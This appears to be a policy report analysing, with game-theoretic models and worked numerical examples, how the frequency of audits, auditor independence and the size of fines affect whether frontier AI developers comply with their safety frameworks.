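# How the frequency of audits and the choice of auditor affect compliance by AI developers

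## What an audit of an AI developer is, and the basic model of inspection

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws that single them out do so by training compute, revenue or spending. Many of these companies publish a safety framework, a document stating which severe risks they test their models for and what they will do when a model reaches given thresholds. Keeping these promises takes time and money. Testing may delay a release for weeks, good security staff are expensive, and limits on how employees may use an unreleased model reduce the work it can do for them. A developer can avoid these delays and expenses by skipping a promised measure, and outsiders would usually not notice. Compliance means doing what a law, a standard or the developer's own framework requires. If it is to rest on more than trust, someone has to check it,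 which raises the questions of how often to check and who should do it.

Economists and game theorists have studied a general form of this problem since the early 1960s, when it arose in arms control. Their basic model is simple enough to work through by hand, and it connects the frequency of audits and the choice of auditor more closely than the policy debate usually does.

### Audits, evaluations and self-assessments

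An audit compares what an organisation does with what someone has said it should do. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) stresses this comparison and describes the three conventional types of audit. In a first-party audit, a company audits itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner, or someone the partner hires, audits the company, typically to check the terms of the contract. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body audits the company, usually against standards fixed beforehand. People disagree about how to classify a consultant whom the company picks and pays. Some would call the consultant a third party, while others would say that the payment means the consultant is not external at all.

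In this report, an "audit" is an outside check, including an official inspection, that uses non-public information to assess whether a developer complies. A developer's report on its own conduct is a self-assessment, not an audit, however thorough it is. Journalists and academics who test a public chatbot may find serious problems, but they lack access to the company's records, so their work is not an audit in this sense. Raji and colleagues note that such work does not conventionally count as auditing either.

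An evaluation is narrower than an audit because it tests only what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can carry out a cyberattack without help. Evaluations give an auditor evidence, but a model can pass every test even if its developer is breaking its own rules. Evaluations leave most of the auditor's questions unanswered, such as whether the developer ran the tests it had promised on the version it released, whether the results reached the people who decided on the release, and whether those people did what the framework required.

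*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what an auditor would examine. It proposes that auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Testing records are the obvious starting point, since outsiders rarely learn the conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Security comes next, because someone may steal or tamper with a model. The proposed audits also cover how the company makes safety decisions and how it uses models internally, because models that customers never use can still cause harm. For all this, an auditor would need model internals, details of the training process, figures on how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

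How far anyone can rely on an audit depends on how much the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four assurance levels. At the lower levels, the auditor depends heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level and judge that the top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

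The third-party audit systems that Raji and colleagues survey include both public and private auditors. For example, public agencies inspect US nursing homes, while private parties check children's toys. An AI developer's auditor could be a government inspector, employed by a public body, or a private auditor, which may be a company or a non-profit. A private auditor that needs a government licence or designation to do the work is a licensed verifier, which US bills call an independent verification organization (IVO). An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who has standing access inside the developer, rather than one who visits for a particular engagement.

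### When compliance pays

Suppose that a developer weighs only what it gains by breaking a rule against what it stands to lose. Call the gain b. The loss is less simple, because a violation costs the developer nothing until an auditor looks, finds it and tells someone who can act. Let q be the audit rate, the probability that a given violation faces an audit in a given period. Let d be the probability that an audit finds a violation that exists, and r the probability that an auditor who has found one reports it to someone who can act. F, the penalty, is everything the developer loses once that happens, including fines, liability, delay and lost sales. The developer then complies when

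b < q × d × r × F

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the reasoning behind this inequality to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, who treated the decision to offend as weighing the gain against the probability of detection and the severity of punishment. This report splits that probability into q, d and r, which is not standard, so that one expression covers both audit frequency and the choice of auditor. Frequency affects q. The choice of auditor affects d, which depends on skill and access, and r, which depends on independence. It may also affect F, if one auditor's report triggers sanctions and another's does not.

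In an invented example, a violation gains the developer $10 million and the penalty is $100 million. Audits find 80% of violations, and the auditor reports half of what it finds. The developer is then indifferent between violating and complying when q is 10 / (0.8 × 0.5 × 100), or 25%. Out of a hundred violations at that rate, auditors examine 25, find 20 and report 10. The ten penalties total $1 billion, which equals the gain from the hundred violations. With a more independent auditor who reports everything, r rises to 1 and the threshold drops to 12.5%, so half as many audits deter violations equally well.

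More frequent audits cannot deter a violation if the auditor reports too few of its findings or the penalty is too small. The audit rate cannot go above 100%, so in this example an auditor who reports less than one finding in eight leaves the violation profitable even if an audit is certain. The violation also remains profitable if the auditor reports half its findings and the penalty is below 25. A government that doubled the number of audits but kept an auditor who reports so few findings would spend more without deterring the violation.

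Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, derive a similar condition for companies under India's data-protection law. In their model, a company complies when the yearly cost of compliance is below ρ(F + L), where F is the fine, L is the reputational loss, and ρ is the joint probability that a breach occurs and that the authority detects and punishes it. With illustrative values of 10 for the compliance cost, 250 for the fine and 100 for the reputational loss (in units of ten million rupees), the company complies if ρ is above about 3%. They infer that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches is the weak point, since the fine is already large. Because ρ depends on a breach occurring, a company with poor safeguards goes unpunished in this model if there is no breach, whereas an auditor can find missing safeguards before one occurs.

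### The inspection game

So far the audit rate has been a fixed number. In practice, someone chooses it based on how developers behave, and developers take the audits into account when deciding whether to comply. An inspection game models this situation. An inspector decides whether to inspect and a firm decides whether to comply, each anticipating what the other will do.

Dresher (1962) built an early version of the model at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. His inspector could make only a fixed number of examinations and had to spread them over a longer series of items or events. These might be weapons coming off an assembly line under a production limit, or seismic tremors under a nuclear test ban. Researchers have since applied such models to tax auditing, fare evasion and pollution control. *Inspection games*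 (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) is the standard survey and also covers accounting and insurance.

When the model is applied to AI developers, the inspector is whoever decides whether to audit them. An audit costs the inspector 2, and a reported violation is worth 40 to it. The earlier values, with r at one half, give these average payoffs:

| | Inspector orders an audit | Inspector orders no audit |
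|---|---|---|
| Developer violates | developer −30, inspector +14 | developer +10, inspector 0 |
| Developer complies | developer 0, inspector −2 | developer 0, inspector 0 |

The −30 is the gain of 10 minus an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.5 × 100. The 14 is 0.8 × 0.5 × 40 minus the cost of the audit.

In every cell of this table, one side would do better by switching. If the developer violates, the inspector prefers to audit. If the inspector audits, the developer prefers to comply. If the developer complies, the inspector prefers not to audit, which saves it 2. If the inspector does not audit, the developer prefers to violate. The only equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, where the inspector audits with some probability, the developer violates with some probability, and neither can do better by changing its own. One can read the probability of a violation as the share of developers,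 or of safety measures, for which a violation occurs.

In equilibrium, each side's probability must leave the other side indifferent. The developer is indifferent at an audit rate of 25%, as before. The inspector is indifferent when the expected value of an audit, the violation rate times 0.8 × 0.5 × 40, equals its cost of 2, which gives a violation rate of 12.5%. If the auditor reports everything it finds, each audit is worth more to the inspector, which will order audits even when violations are fairly rare, so the equilibrium violation rate falls to 6.25%.

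The developer's payoffs thus fix how often the inspector audits, and the inspector's payoffs fix how often the developer violates. This game became well known through a consequence that Tsebelis (1989) drew in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*. A heavier penalty changes only the developer's payoffs, so at equilibrium it lowers the audit rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged. If F doubles to 200, the threshold audit rate halves to 12.5%, and one measure in eight still goes undone. In Tsebelis's own example, drivers slow down when speeding fines go up, but the police respond by patrolling less, until speeding is as common as it was. He called the mistake of treating the police as a fixed risk, like the weather, the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. In his model, rewards for good conduct also reduce enforcement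 and leave violations unchanged.

| Change to the example | Audit rate | Violation rate | Share of violations reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0.5, F = 100) | 25% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Auditor reports everything (r = 1) | 12.5% | 6.25% | 10% |
| Penalty doubles (F = 200) | 12.5% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Cost of an audit halves | 25% | 6.25% | 10% |
| Gain from a violation doubles (b = 20) | 50% | 12.5% | 20% |

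Some of these results are odd. Cheaper audits halve the violation rate without any increase in the number of audits. When competitive pressure doubles what a developer gains from a violation, the developer is audited twice as often and violates no more than before. The share of violations reported always settles at b/F, whichever auditor is used, but the better auditor reaches it with half as many audits.

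The penalty result holds only while the game stays circular. With a penalty of 20, the developer in the example violates even when an audit is certain, so raising F from 20 to 100 greatly reduces violations. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds Tsebelis's game around findings from mostly British criminal-justice research and concludes that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all, though less reliably than measures that reward people for staying within the law.

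It is also unclear whether real players would settle at the equilibrium. Tsebelis argued that they would reach it even if they were not perfectly rational and simply switched to whatever worked better last time. Agarwal and colleagues use the same game to train language models, with one model attempting a task and another deciding whether to check the attempt. As in the basic model, stronger penalties deter bad answers but weaken the incentive to check. However, their analysis also shows that learning players are not generally drawn to the mixed equilibrium. The figures in the table are therefore better read as showing the direction of each change's effect than as forecasts.

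### Committing to an audit rate

The most important assumption in Tsebelis's result is that the inspector relaxes when conduct improves. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) had already examined an inspector who does not. In this game, one player has promised to perform a duty, and the other, the inspector, may occasionally verify that he has. The inspector can announce the probability of inspection in advance. The first player cannot make a similar announcement, because he cannot openly threaten to break his promise. A developer that has published a safety framework is in much the same position.

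Suppose the inspector in the running example commits to an audit rate of 26%, just above the threshold. A violation now brings a gain of 10 and an expected loss of 10.4, so a calculating developer always complies. The inspector audits hardly more than in the original equilibrium, where the developer skipped 12.5% of measures. Nearly all the improvement comes because the developer can no longer expect the inspector to audit less.

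The inspector may find it hard to keep to the announcement. Once every developer complies, each audit costs 2 and finds nothing, so an agency short of staff will be tempted to skip a few. If developers foresee this, the game returns to the mixed equilibrium. An inspector that gets credit only for the violations it reports has a further reason to dislike the arrangement, since it pays for audits and has no violations to report. The public has more reason to favor the arrangement, because the payoffs in the table leave out the harm that violations do. Committed audits cost about 0.5 per period on average. If a violation does 50 in harm to other people, a violation rate of 12.5% does more than 6 in harm on average.

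A statute, a contract or a budget set aside in advance can provide the commitment to inspect, and a law that fixes the interval between audits does so crudely. Commitment also affects the separate question of whether the developer should know the audit date. In a model of costly inspection without fines, Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, finds that a principal who can fully commit inspects some agents at random, while one whose ability to commit is limited does best by inspecting each agent either with certainty or not at all. Random audits may therefore require an institution to have a stronger ability to commit than scheduled audits do.

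*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends Dresher's game to a violator who may offend several times, for instance by diverting nuclear material in batches until there is enough for a bomb. If the inspector commits to its randomised schedule, the other side behaves legally as long as inspections remain, but nothing deters it once they run out. Similarly, if an audit budget ran out by September, a developer could break the rules for the rest of the year without risking an audit.

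When the audit rate is fixed, heavier penalties can deter violations, unlike in Tsebelis's model. At a committed rate of 15%, the expected loss in the example is 6 and the developer violates. Doubling the penalty raises the expected loss to 12, so the developer complies. Whether heavier penalties improve conduct therefore depends on how audits are triggered. Raji and colleagues observe that, because capacity is limited, public inspections more often follow a complaint or a risk score than a universal mandate. This makes them more like Tsebelis's police than Maschler's inspector. An audit that the law requires of every frontier developer at set intervals is closer to Maschler's model. Even then, the penalty F is limited, if only because a company cannot lose more than it has.

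### Scope and repetition

The examples have treated a violation as one thing that an audit either finds or misses. A real auditor has dozens of measures to check and time for some of them. Darapaneni and colleagues work out such a case. A company has 20 controls, the auditor inspects 8, and an inspection reveals a deficient control with probability 0.8. The chance that one audit catches a given deficient control is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%. If the auditor returns every year and draws a fresh sample, the chance of at least one catch over c audits is

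1 − (1 − dm/n)^c

where m of n controls come under inspection each time. Over three years that makes 68.6%.

Limited scope therefore has the same effect on the compliance condition as a lower d. If the auditor reports half its findings, lowering d from 80% to 32% raises the audit rate needed to deter a violation on a single control from 25% to 62.5%.

When an auditor is already competent, coverage and frequency have more room to improve than skill does. In Darapaneni and colleagues' own numbers, raising the detection rate on inspected controls from 0.8 to 1 lifts the chance of detection over three years from 68.6% to 78.4%. Doubling the number of audits over the same period lifts it to about 90%, and doubling the controls inspected at each audit lifts it to about 95%. These results hardly support their conclusion that the yearly cycle matters less than the detection rate within it. With a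 weak auditor whose detection rate starts at 0.2, however, doubling that rate helps slightly more than doubling the number of audits.

The formula also assumes that audits are independent of one another, which overstates the benefit of repeating them. An auditor who checks the same eight of the 20 controls every year will almost certainly catch a deficiency in those eight but never one in the other twelve, so the chance of catching a deficiency over three years is about 40% on average. If the auditor cannot recognise 20% of deficiencies, the chance of detection will never exceed 80%, however many audits that auditor carries out. The problem is greater when auditors differ in whether they report what they find, so how much a further audit adds depends partly on who conducts it. Suppose that half of all auditors report everything and half report nothing. If a developer keeps one auditor for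 three years, the chance that a deficient control is found and reported is 34%, compared with about 41% if a new auditor is drawn at random each year.

Sampling is also much better at exposing a widespread failure than an isolated one. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the probability of selecting at least one of k bad items as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of selecting any particular one. If p is 10%, a sample will almost certainly include at least one of fifty bad items, but a single bad item will be missed nine times out of ten. In the example of the twenty controls, a company with five deficient controls has roughly an 88% chance of being caught on at least one in the first audit. A developer that neglects its whole framework should therefore expect to be caught fairly soon, but sampling is much less likely to catch one that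 cuts corners only on the test that would have delayed an important release.

Dresher also warned in his memorandum that the inspected party may tamper with the population from which the inspector draws a sample, to make detection less likely. An AI developer could do this by keeping incomplete logs, or by making a decision in conversation and never writing it down.

### What the model takes for granted

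The basic model assumes that a developer calculates whether to comply and knows the audit rate and the penalty. Real developers may comply out of conviction, or because their staff would leave if they did not. They may also break the rules through confusion, without anyone having considered the penalty. A developer's decision depends more on how often it believes audits happen than on the actual rate, and the two can differ for years when an audit regime is new.

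The model also needs rules clear enough that both sides know what a violation is. Speed limits are this clear. Many safety frameworks, which promise adequate mitigation or appropriate security, are only partly so, and an auditor may in good faith find a breach where the developer sees none. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that both players have an interest in avoiding false alarms, which the simplest inspection games ignore. False alarms weaken deterrence because a developer that risks punishment either way gains less by complying. If auditors in the running example wrongly find a violation at one compliant developer in ten, and report it as often as they report real ones, the threshold audit rate rises from 25% to about 29%. The commitment result can still hold when false alarms are possible. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992)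 allows for them and still obtains legal behaviour under assumptions it describes as reasonable, provided that the inspector tells the other side its procedures in advance.

Finally, the inspection game covers only violations in which the developer knows its duty and chooses not to perform it. Some of the worst risks of frontier models may involve no violation. For example, a company could follow its framework exactly and still miss a dangerous capability that nobody thought to test for. An auditor might find it, which would be a good reason to have auditors, but b, q, d, r and F have no bearing on a danger that the developer does not know it is creating.

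## The case for rare audits with heavy penalties

The loss a developer expects from not complying depends on the audit rate multiplied by the penalty, so a government can lower one and raise the other without changing that loss. Audits take up skilled people's time, while a fine mostly moves money from a company to the treasury. One school of economists therefore holds that a government should audit rarely and punish heavily.

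### Becker's argument

Becker (1968) asked what mix of enforcement and punishment minimizes society's total loss, which he defined as the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the social cost of punishing them. Prison is a loss to both the offender and the public, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing beyond collection because someone else receives the money the offender pays.

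Suppose offenders are risk neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome. If the government halves the chance of conviction and doubles the fine, offenders commit as many offences as before and do the same harm, but the government spends less on police and courts. It can then save more by repeating the change. Becker concluded that, on these assumptions, the loss to society is smallest when the probability of conviction is close to zero and the fine is high enough to offset that low probability.

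In the earlier example, with a gain of $10 million and a penalty of $100 million, the developer was indifferent between complying and violating at an audit rate of 25%. If an audit costs $2 million, auditing at that rate costs $500,000 per period on average. With a penalty of $1 billion, the rate needed for indifference falls to 2.5% and the average cost to $50,000. A developer that complies pays no fine in either case, provided that auditors make no mistakes.

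Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, add that the government should accept slightly too little deterrence. If the expected fine equals the harm, the people only just deterred would have gained about as much from the act as it would have harmed others. Letting them go ahead causes society almost no net loss and saves money on enforcement. *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (1989) similarly argues that deterring everyone is often not worth the expense, even for acts that society would like to stop altogether, such as tax evasion.

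Polinsky and Shavell thought governments made far too little use of fines. In 1995 the US tax authorities audited 1.7% of individual returns and usually charged a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, so a taxpayer who underpaid by a dollar could expect to lose about two cents. Fines on companies for breaking health and safety rules were often tiny relative to the companies' assets. They argued that in such areas a government could double the fines, cut its spending on enforcement and deter violations as well as before. They also thought deterrence was too weak in many areas, which could justify both higher fines and more spending on enforcement.

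The same reasoning applies to reports that companies or individuals file about themselves. Mookherjee and Png showed in 1989 that an authority able to commit to an audit policy can do best by checking a random fraction of such reports. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses a simple version of the calculation. A false claim earns, on average, its payment minus the audit probability times the penalty, so it stops being profitable once the audit probability reaches the payment divided by the penalty. The paper cites Chinese fines of five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export. With fines that large, checking 10% to 20% of exports would remove the profit, if every check exposed the offence. A regulator could similarly rerun a random few of the tests whose results AI developers report to it, though it would need to rerun more if reruns sometimes missed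 a false result.

### Small fines and a watched group

Becker's argument depends on large fines, which many regulators cannot impose. Winston Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) shows how a regulator can get more compliance from small fines. Harrington started from a puzzle that *Regulatory Dealing* summarises. The US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it observed, and the expected penalty for a firm it did pursue was small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied a significant part of the time.

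In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into an ordinary group, which it seldom inspects, and a watched group, which it inspects often. It moves a firm to the watched group when an inspection finds a violation, and the firm can return to the ordinary group by passing a later inspection.

An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Compliance costs a firm 10 per period. Each period, inspectors visit 10% of the ordinary group and 50% of the watched group, and they find and report every violation at the firms they visit. A violator caught in the ordinary group pays no fine but moves to the watched group, where the fine is 4. If firms complied only when the expected fine exceeded the cost of compliance, none would comply even in the watched group, where the expected fine is only 2.

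A firm that never complies, however, ends up in the watched group permanently and pays 2 per period on average. If it complies only while in the watched group, it spends an average of ten periods in the ordinary group before an inspector catches it, and two in the watched group before it passes an inspection. It therefore pays for compliance in two periods out of twelve.

| What the firm does | Share of periods in compliance | Average cost per period |
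|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 100% | 10 |
| Complies only in the watched group | 17% | 1.67 |
| Never complies | 0% | 2 |

A firm spends least by complying while it is in the watched group, because passing an inspection then leads to a long period with little scrutiny. The regulator carries out two inspections per firm every twelve periods. If it spread the same number evenly over all firms, the expected fine would be 0.67, which is too low to make any firm comply.

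The regulator can get more compliance by making it harder for firms to leave the watched group. If only one passed inspection in five earned release, firms would spend half their time in the watched group and comply half the time. They would do so only if the fine were above 10, because otherwise it would be cheaper never to comply. In this version of the model, the share of periods in compliance cannot exceed the expected fine in the watched group divided by the cost of compliance. Full compliance therefore still requires the expected fine in that group to be at least as large as the cost of compliance.

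Harrington's result also depends on what the regulator knows. It assumes identical firms with known compliance costs, and Raymond (1999) shows in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* that it need not hold when the regulator does not know those costs. *Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation of the puzzle, in which the agency tolerates violations in some contexts in exchange for more compliance in others. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's model in a laboratory by moving participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, and a simple model of imperfect rationality accounted for the difference.

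A regulator could apply the same idea to AI developers by auditing a company more closely after a violation, until it had a clean record. But in the example, firms break the rules in ten periods out of twelve. That rate may be tolerable for a pollutant whose harm depends on the total discharged over many years. It is much less attractive for safety tests, because a developer in the ordinary group could skip the one test that would have revealed a dangerous model.

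### What a company can lose

Raising a fine beyond a company's total assets has no effect on the company's decisions, because it cannot pay more than it owns. Shavell examined this judgment-proof problem in 1986. The limit on the penalty also sets a minimum audit rate. Suppose a developer could lose at most $1 billion and auditors find and report 40% of violations. Deterring a violation that gains the developer $10 million then takes an audit rate of 2.5%. For a gain of $200 million the rate is 50%. For $500 million it would be 125%, so even an audit that was certain to happen would not be enough. Rare audits can therefore deter only violations whose gain is small compared with what the company has to lose.

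Polinsky and Shavell reply that the authorities can fine the dangerous act instead of the harm. Their example is a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. A fine for the rupture would have to be $10 million, which the owner may not have. If the authorities always discovered the tank, a $1 million fine for using it would deter equally well.

Audits make it possible to fine AI developers for omitting a safeguard before the omission causes harm. Suppose that an omission creates a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage. No developer could be relied on to pay $100 billion afterwards, but a large one might be able to pay a fine of $1 billion, the expected damage, for the omission itself. If auditors find and report only one omission in ten, however, the fine has to rise to $10 billion to deter developers equally. Less frequent audits therefore require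 larger fines, which developers may again be unable to pay.

Penalties can also apply to people inside the company. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*, noted that employees and corporate officers had become more common targets of environmental penalties over the previous decade. Penalizing individuals helps when the company is nearly insolvent, but executives own less than their companies, so very severe personal penalties soon require prison. Polinsky and Shavell recommend imposing the largest possible fines before resorting to prison, because prison costs society more. Regulators could also order a company to withdraw a model, which can hurt even a company with little cash because it loses future sales.

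### Whether anyone would impose the penalty

Becker himself saw that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. He noted that in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, the law prescribed death for many less serious offences but the authorities seldom carried it out. If doubling a fine makes a court half as likely to impose it, deterrence stays the same. Politicians may be just as reluctant to ruin a developer whose staff and customers did nothing wrong. An auditor who expects a report to close the company might also classify a serious finding as minor, which would lower r as F rises.

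Some reluctance to impose heavy penalties is justified, because auditors and courts make mistakes. Block and Sidak, in *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence*, argue against exorbitant but rarely imposed penalties for price fixing because prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake healthy competition for collusion. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, add that companies at risk of wrongful punishment may take excessive precautions or abandon a worthwhile activity. Both risks are considerable for AI developers while their frameworks remain vaguely worded.

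Polinsky and Shavell also argue against giving every violation the maximum fine. If a developer faces the same ruinous fine for a missing document as for a missing safeguard, it has no reason to avoid the more serious violation. They call the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence. Where a single inspection can uncover many kinds of violation, as an audit of a developer can, they recommend a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, up to the maximum. With a 10% chance of detection, a violation that does $1 million in expected harm would carry a fine of $10 million, and only the most harmful violations would reach the maximum. A supporter of rare audits can accept this graduated scale and still favour very heavy fines for the worst violations.

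The argument is harder to apply to very severe harm. Becker's approach minimises society's total losses while allowing some offences, which adds little to those losses when offenders gain about as much as others lose. That is no longer true when the harm is far larger than any fine a company can pay. A developer might gain $500 million by skipping a safeguard while creating $5 billion in expected harm. If the largest fine it can pay, multiplied by the chance of paying it, is below $500 million, the developer goes ahead, and society loses much more than it saved on audits. A later fine also cannot reverse deaths or the theft of a model.

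### Whether heavier penalties make inspectors relax

Tsebelis's result, which is often cited against heavy penalties, is consistent with Becker's claim that they save money. In the inspection game, a larger penalty leads to fewer audits and no more violations, which is the exchange Becker recommended. The result is a problem for a government that raises penalties to reduce violations.

An authority that commits to an audit rate avoids the problem. Das and colleagues prove that when an authority fixes its audit policy in advance, raising the penalty can only help it, even if the people it audits settle on the equilibrium that is worst for it.

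Laboratory experiments also suggest that the equilibrium understates the effect of penalties. In Rauhut's *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), heavier punishment led participants to inspect less, as the theory predicts, but it also reduced offending, which the theory predicts would not change. Participants in the offender's role apparently reacted to the size of the penalty without fully anticipating the inspectors' response. A company with lawyers and years of experience with its regulator may anticipate that response better than volunteers playing for small sums. The experiments give some reason to expect heavier penalties to improve conduct, but they are a poor guide to how much.

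### What the proposed fines would deter

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill drafted for the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks and have a yearly audit. A violation would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and each day it continued would count as a separate violation, so one that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million. The European Union's AI Act generally caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover. That cap would be $1.2 billion for a developer with an assumed turnover of $40 billion.

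Assume also that there is one audit a year, that the auditor finds and reports half of all violations, and that authorities always impose the maximum fine. Each fine would then deter violations that gain the developer up to half the fine. The last column compares that limit with the developer's average monthly turnover, about $3.3 billion.

| Violation and penalty | Fine | Largest gain deterred | Share of a month's turnover |
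|---|---|---|---|
| One day at $1 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | 0.015% |
| One year at $1 million a day | $365 million | about $183 million | 5.5% |
| 3% of annual turnover | $1.2 billion | $600 million | 18% |

A developer might break its framework to avoid delaying a leading model by a month. The value of that month is uncertain, so these figures are illustrative. If the model would bring in a quarter of the developer's turnover and half of that is profit, the delay costs about $417 million. A year of daily fines would not deter the violation, but the 3% fine would. If the delay also let a rival win customers worth another $200 million in profit, neither penalty would be enough to deter it.

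If a violation continues until an auditor finds it, a daily fine adds up to a larger total when audits are rarer. An audit every two years would raise the total to $730 million. This works for a lasting failure such as weak security, but it may not work for a skipped test. A court might decide that the violation continues for as long as the model is on sale, or that it ended on the day of release, in which case the fine would be $1 million.

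The same penalty is also a much heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. The bill counts a developer as large if, over three years, its revenue exceeded $50 million and it spent at least $1 billion on AI. For a company near that revenue threshold, $365 million is about seven times its revenue over the three years. For the developer with a turnover of $40 billion, it is less than 1% of one year's turnover. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) finds that when offenders differ in wealth, the best single fine is generally below what the richest could pay. Setting the penalty as a percentage of turnover adjusts for size, although turnover is an imperfect measure of what a company can afford.

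At these amounts, audits have to be frequent. A fine of $1.2 billion deters a gain of $417 million only if the audit rate is at least 70%. With an audit one year in five, the fine would have to be about $4.2 billion, which is more than 10% of annual turnover. Lost customers and lawsuits would add to the penalty and so lower the required fine and audit rate, while an auditor who missed or withheld more than half the violations would raise them. A government following Becker's advice would have to raise the maximum fine severalfold before it cut the number of audits.

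## The case for frequent or continuous audits

Heavier fines can replace audits only as a deterrent. They do nothing about weaknesses the developer has not noticed, and they do not end violations already under way. More frequent audits (a higher audit rate q) also deter violations, and they shorten the time a violation lasts, which reduces the harm whether or not the developer meant to break a rule.

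### How long a violation lasts

Suppose that a violation starts at a random moment, that auditors come every T months, and that each audit finds the violation with probability d. The developer stops as soon as an auditor finds it. On average the next audit is T/2 months away. Every audit that misses the violation lets it run for another T months, and auditors miss it 1/d − 1 times on average before they find it. The average duration is therefore

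T/2 + T × (1/d − 1) = T × (1/d − 1/2)

If each audit has a 50% chance of detecting the violation (d = 0.5), auditors miss it once on average before finding it. With yearly audits, the violation lasts 18 months on average, which is six months before the first audit plus 12 months for the miss. With quarterly audits, it lasts 4.5 months.

| Average duration in months | Yearly | Half-yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
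|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits find 25% of violations | 42 | 21 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Audits find 50% | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Audits find all | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Halving the interval between audits always halves the duration of violations. A better auditor can shorten violations as much, since a yearly audit that finds every violation ends them sooner than a half-yearly audit that finds half. If auditors report only a share r of the violations they find, d × r replaces d in the formula. An auditor who finds half of all violations and reports half of those therefore belongs in the top row, where a violation lasts three and a half years under yearly audits.

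When a violation saves money every month, stopping it sooner also strengthens deterrence. A developer that saves $2 million a month by understaffing its security team would gain $36 million on average before a yearly auditor stopped it, but only $9 million before a quarterly auditor did. A $20 million penalty would therefore deter the developer only if the audits were quarterly.

The formula assumes that a violation continues until someone finds it. Some violations end before then, for instance when a developer relaxes its security for six weeks to finish a training run. The chance that an audit falls within those six weeks is about 12% with yearly audits and 46% with quarterly ones. A later auditor may still discover the lapse if the records are good, and a penalty may follow, but by then a thief could have copied the model.

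### Why AI developers may need shorter intervals

In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, doubt that this is enough for frontier developers. They cite estimates that the computing power used to train notable models doubles about every six months and that a major model appears about every 110 days. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had also doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and new teams may not follow the procedures that an auditor examined a few months earlier. The paper covers internal audit, whose staff report to the company's own board, but an outside auditor's findings go out of date for the same reasons.

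Outside threats can change just as quickly. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An auditor who found the company's safeguards adequate that summer would have judged them against a milder threat.

A developer that released a major model every 110 days would release about three between yearly audits. The average release would be six months old when the auditor arrived, and newer models would have superseded most of them. Anthropic released models at least this fast in 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March and published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Claude Mythos Preview came between the two models. An auditor who visited only in December would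 have reviewed at least these three models after their release.

METR published its reviews of parts of Anthropic's risk reports roughly two to three months after the reports themselves, which is most of a 110-day release cycle. Its review of part of the February 2026 report came out on 8 May, and its reviews of two parts of the August report came out on 20 October and 5 November. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* applies only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not to Mythos Preview. If a developer waits for the finished review before acting, the wait adds to the durations in the table. Two and a half months is a small addition to a duration of 18 months, but it lengthens one of 4.5 months by more than half, so quarterly audits lose much of their advantage unless auditors also report faster.

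Some audit findings stay accurate longer than others. Gomez and colleagues expect conclusions about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because users keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Logging and access controls change more slowly, and the rules on who may approve a release change least. This is a reason to audit different parts of a company at different intervals.

### Yearly, quarterly and triggered audits

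Yearly audits suit aspects of a developer's operations that change slowly, such as board oversight and core security infrastructure. Gomez and colleagues treat yearly audits as the professional baseline, and both Illinois law and the proposed FRONTIER Act set the same interval. Staff can plan for a yearly audit and still have most of the year for other work.

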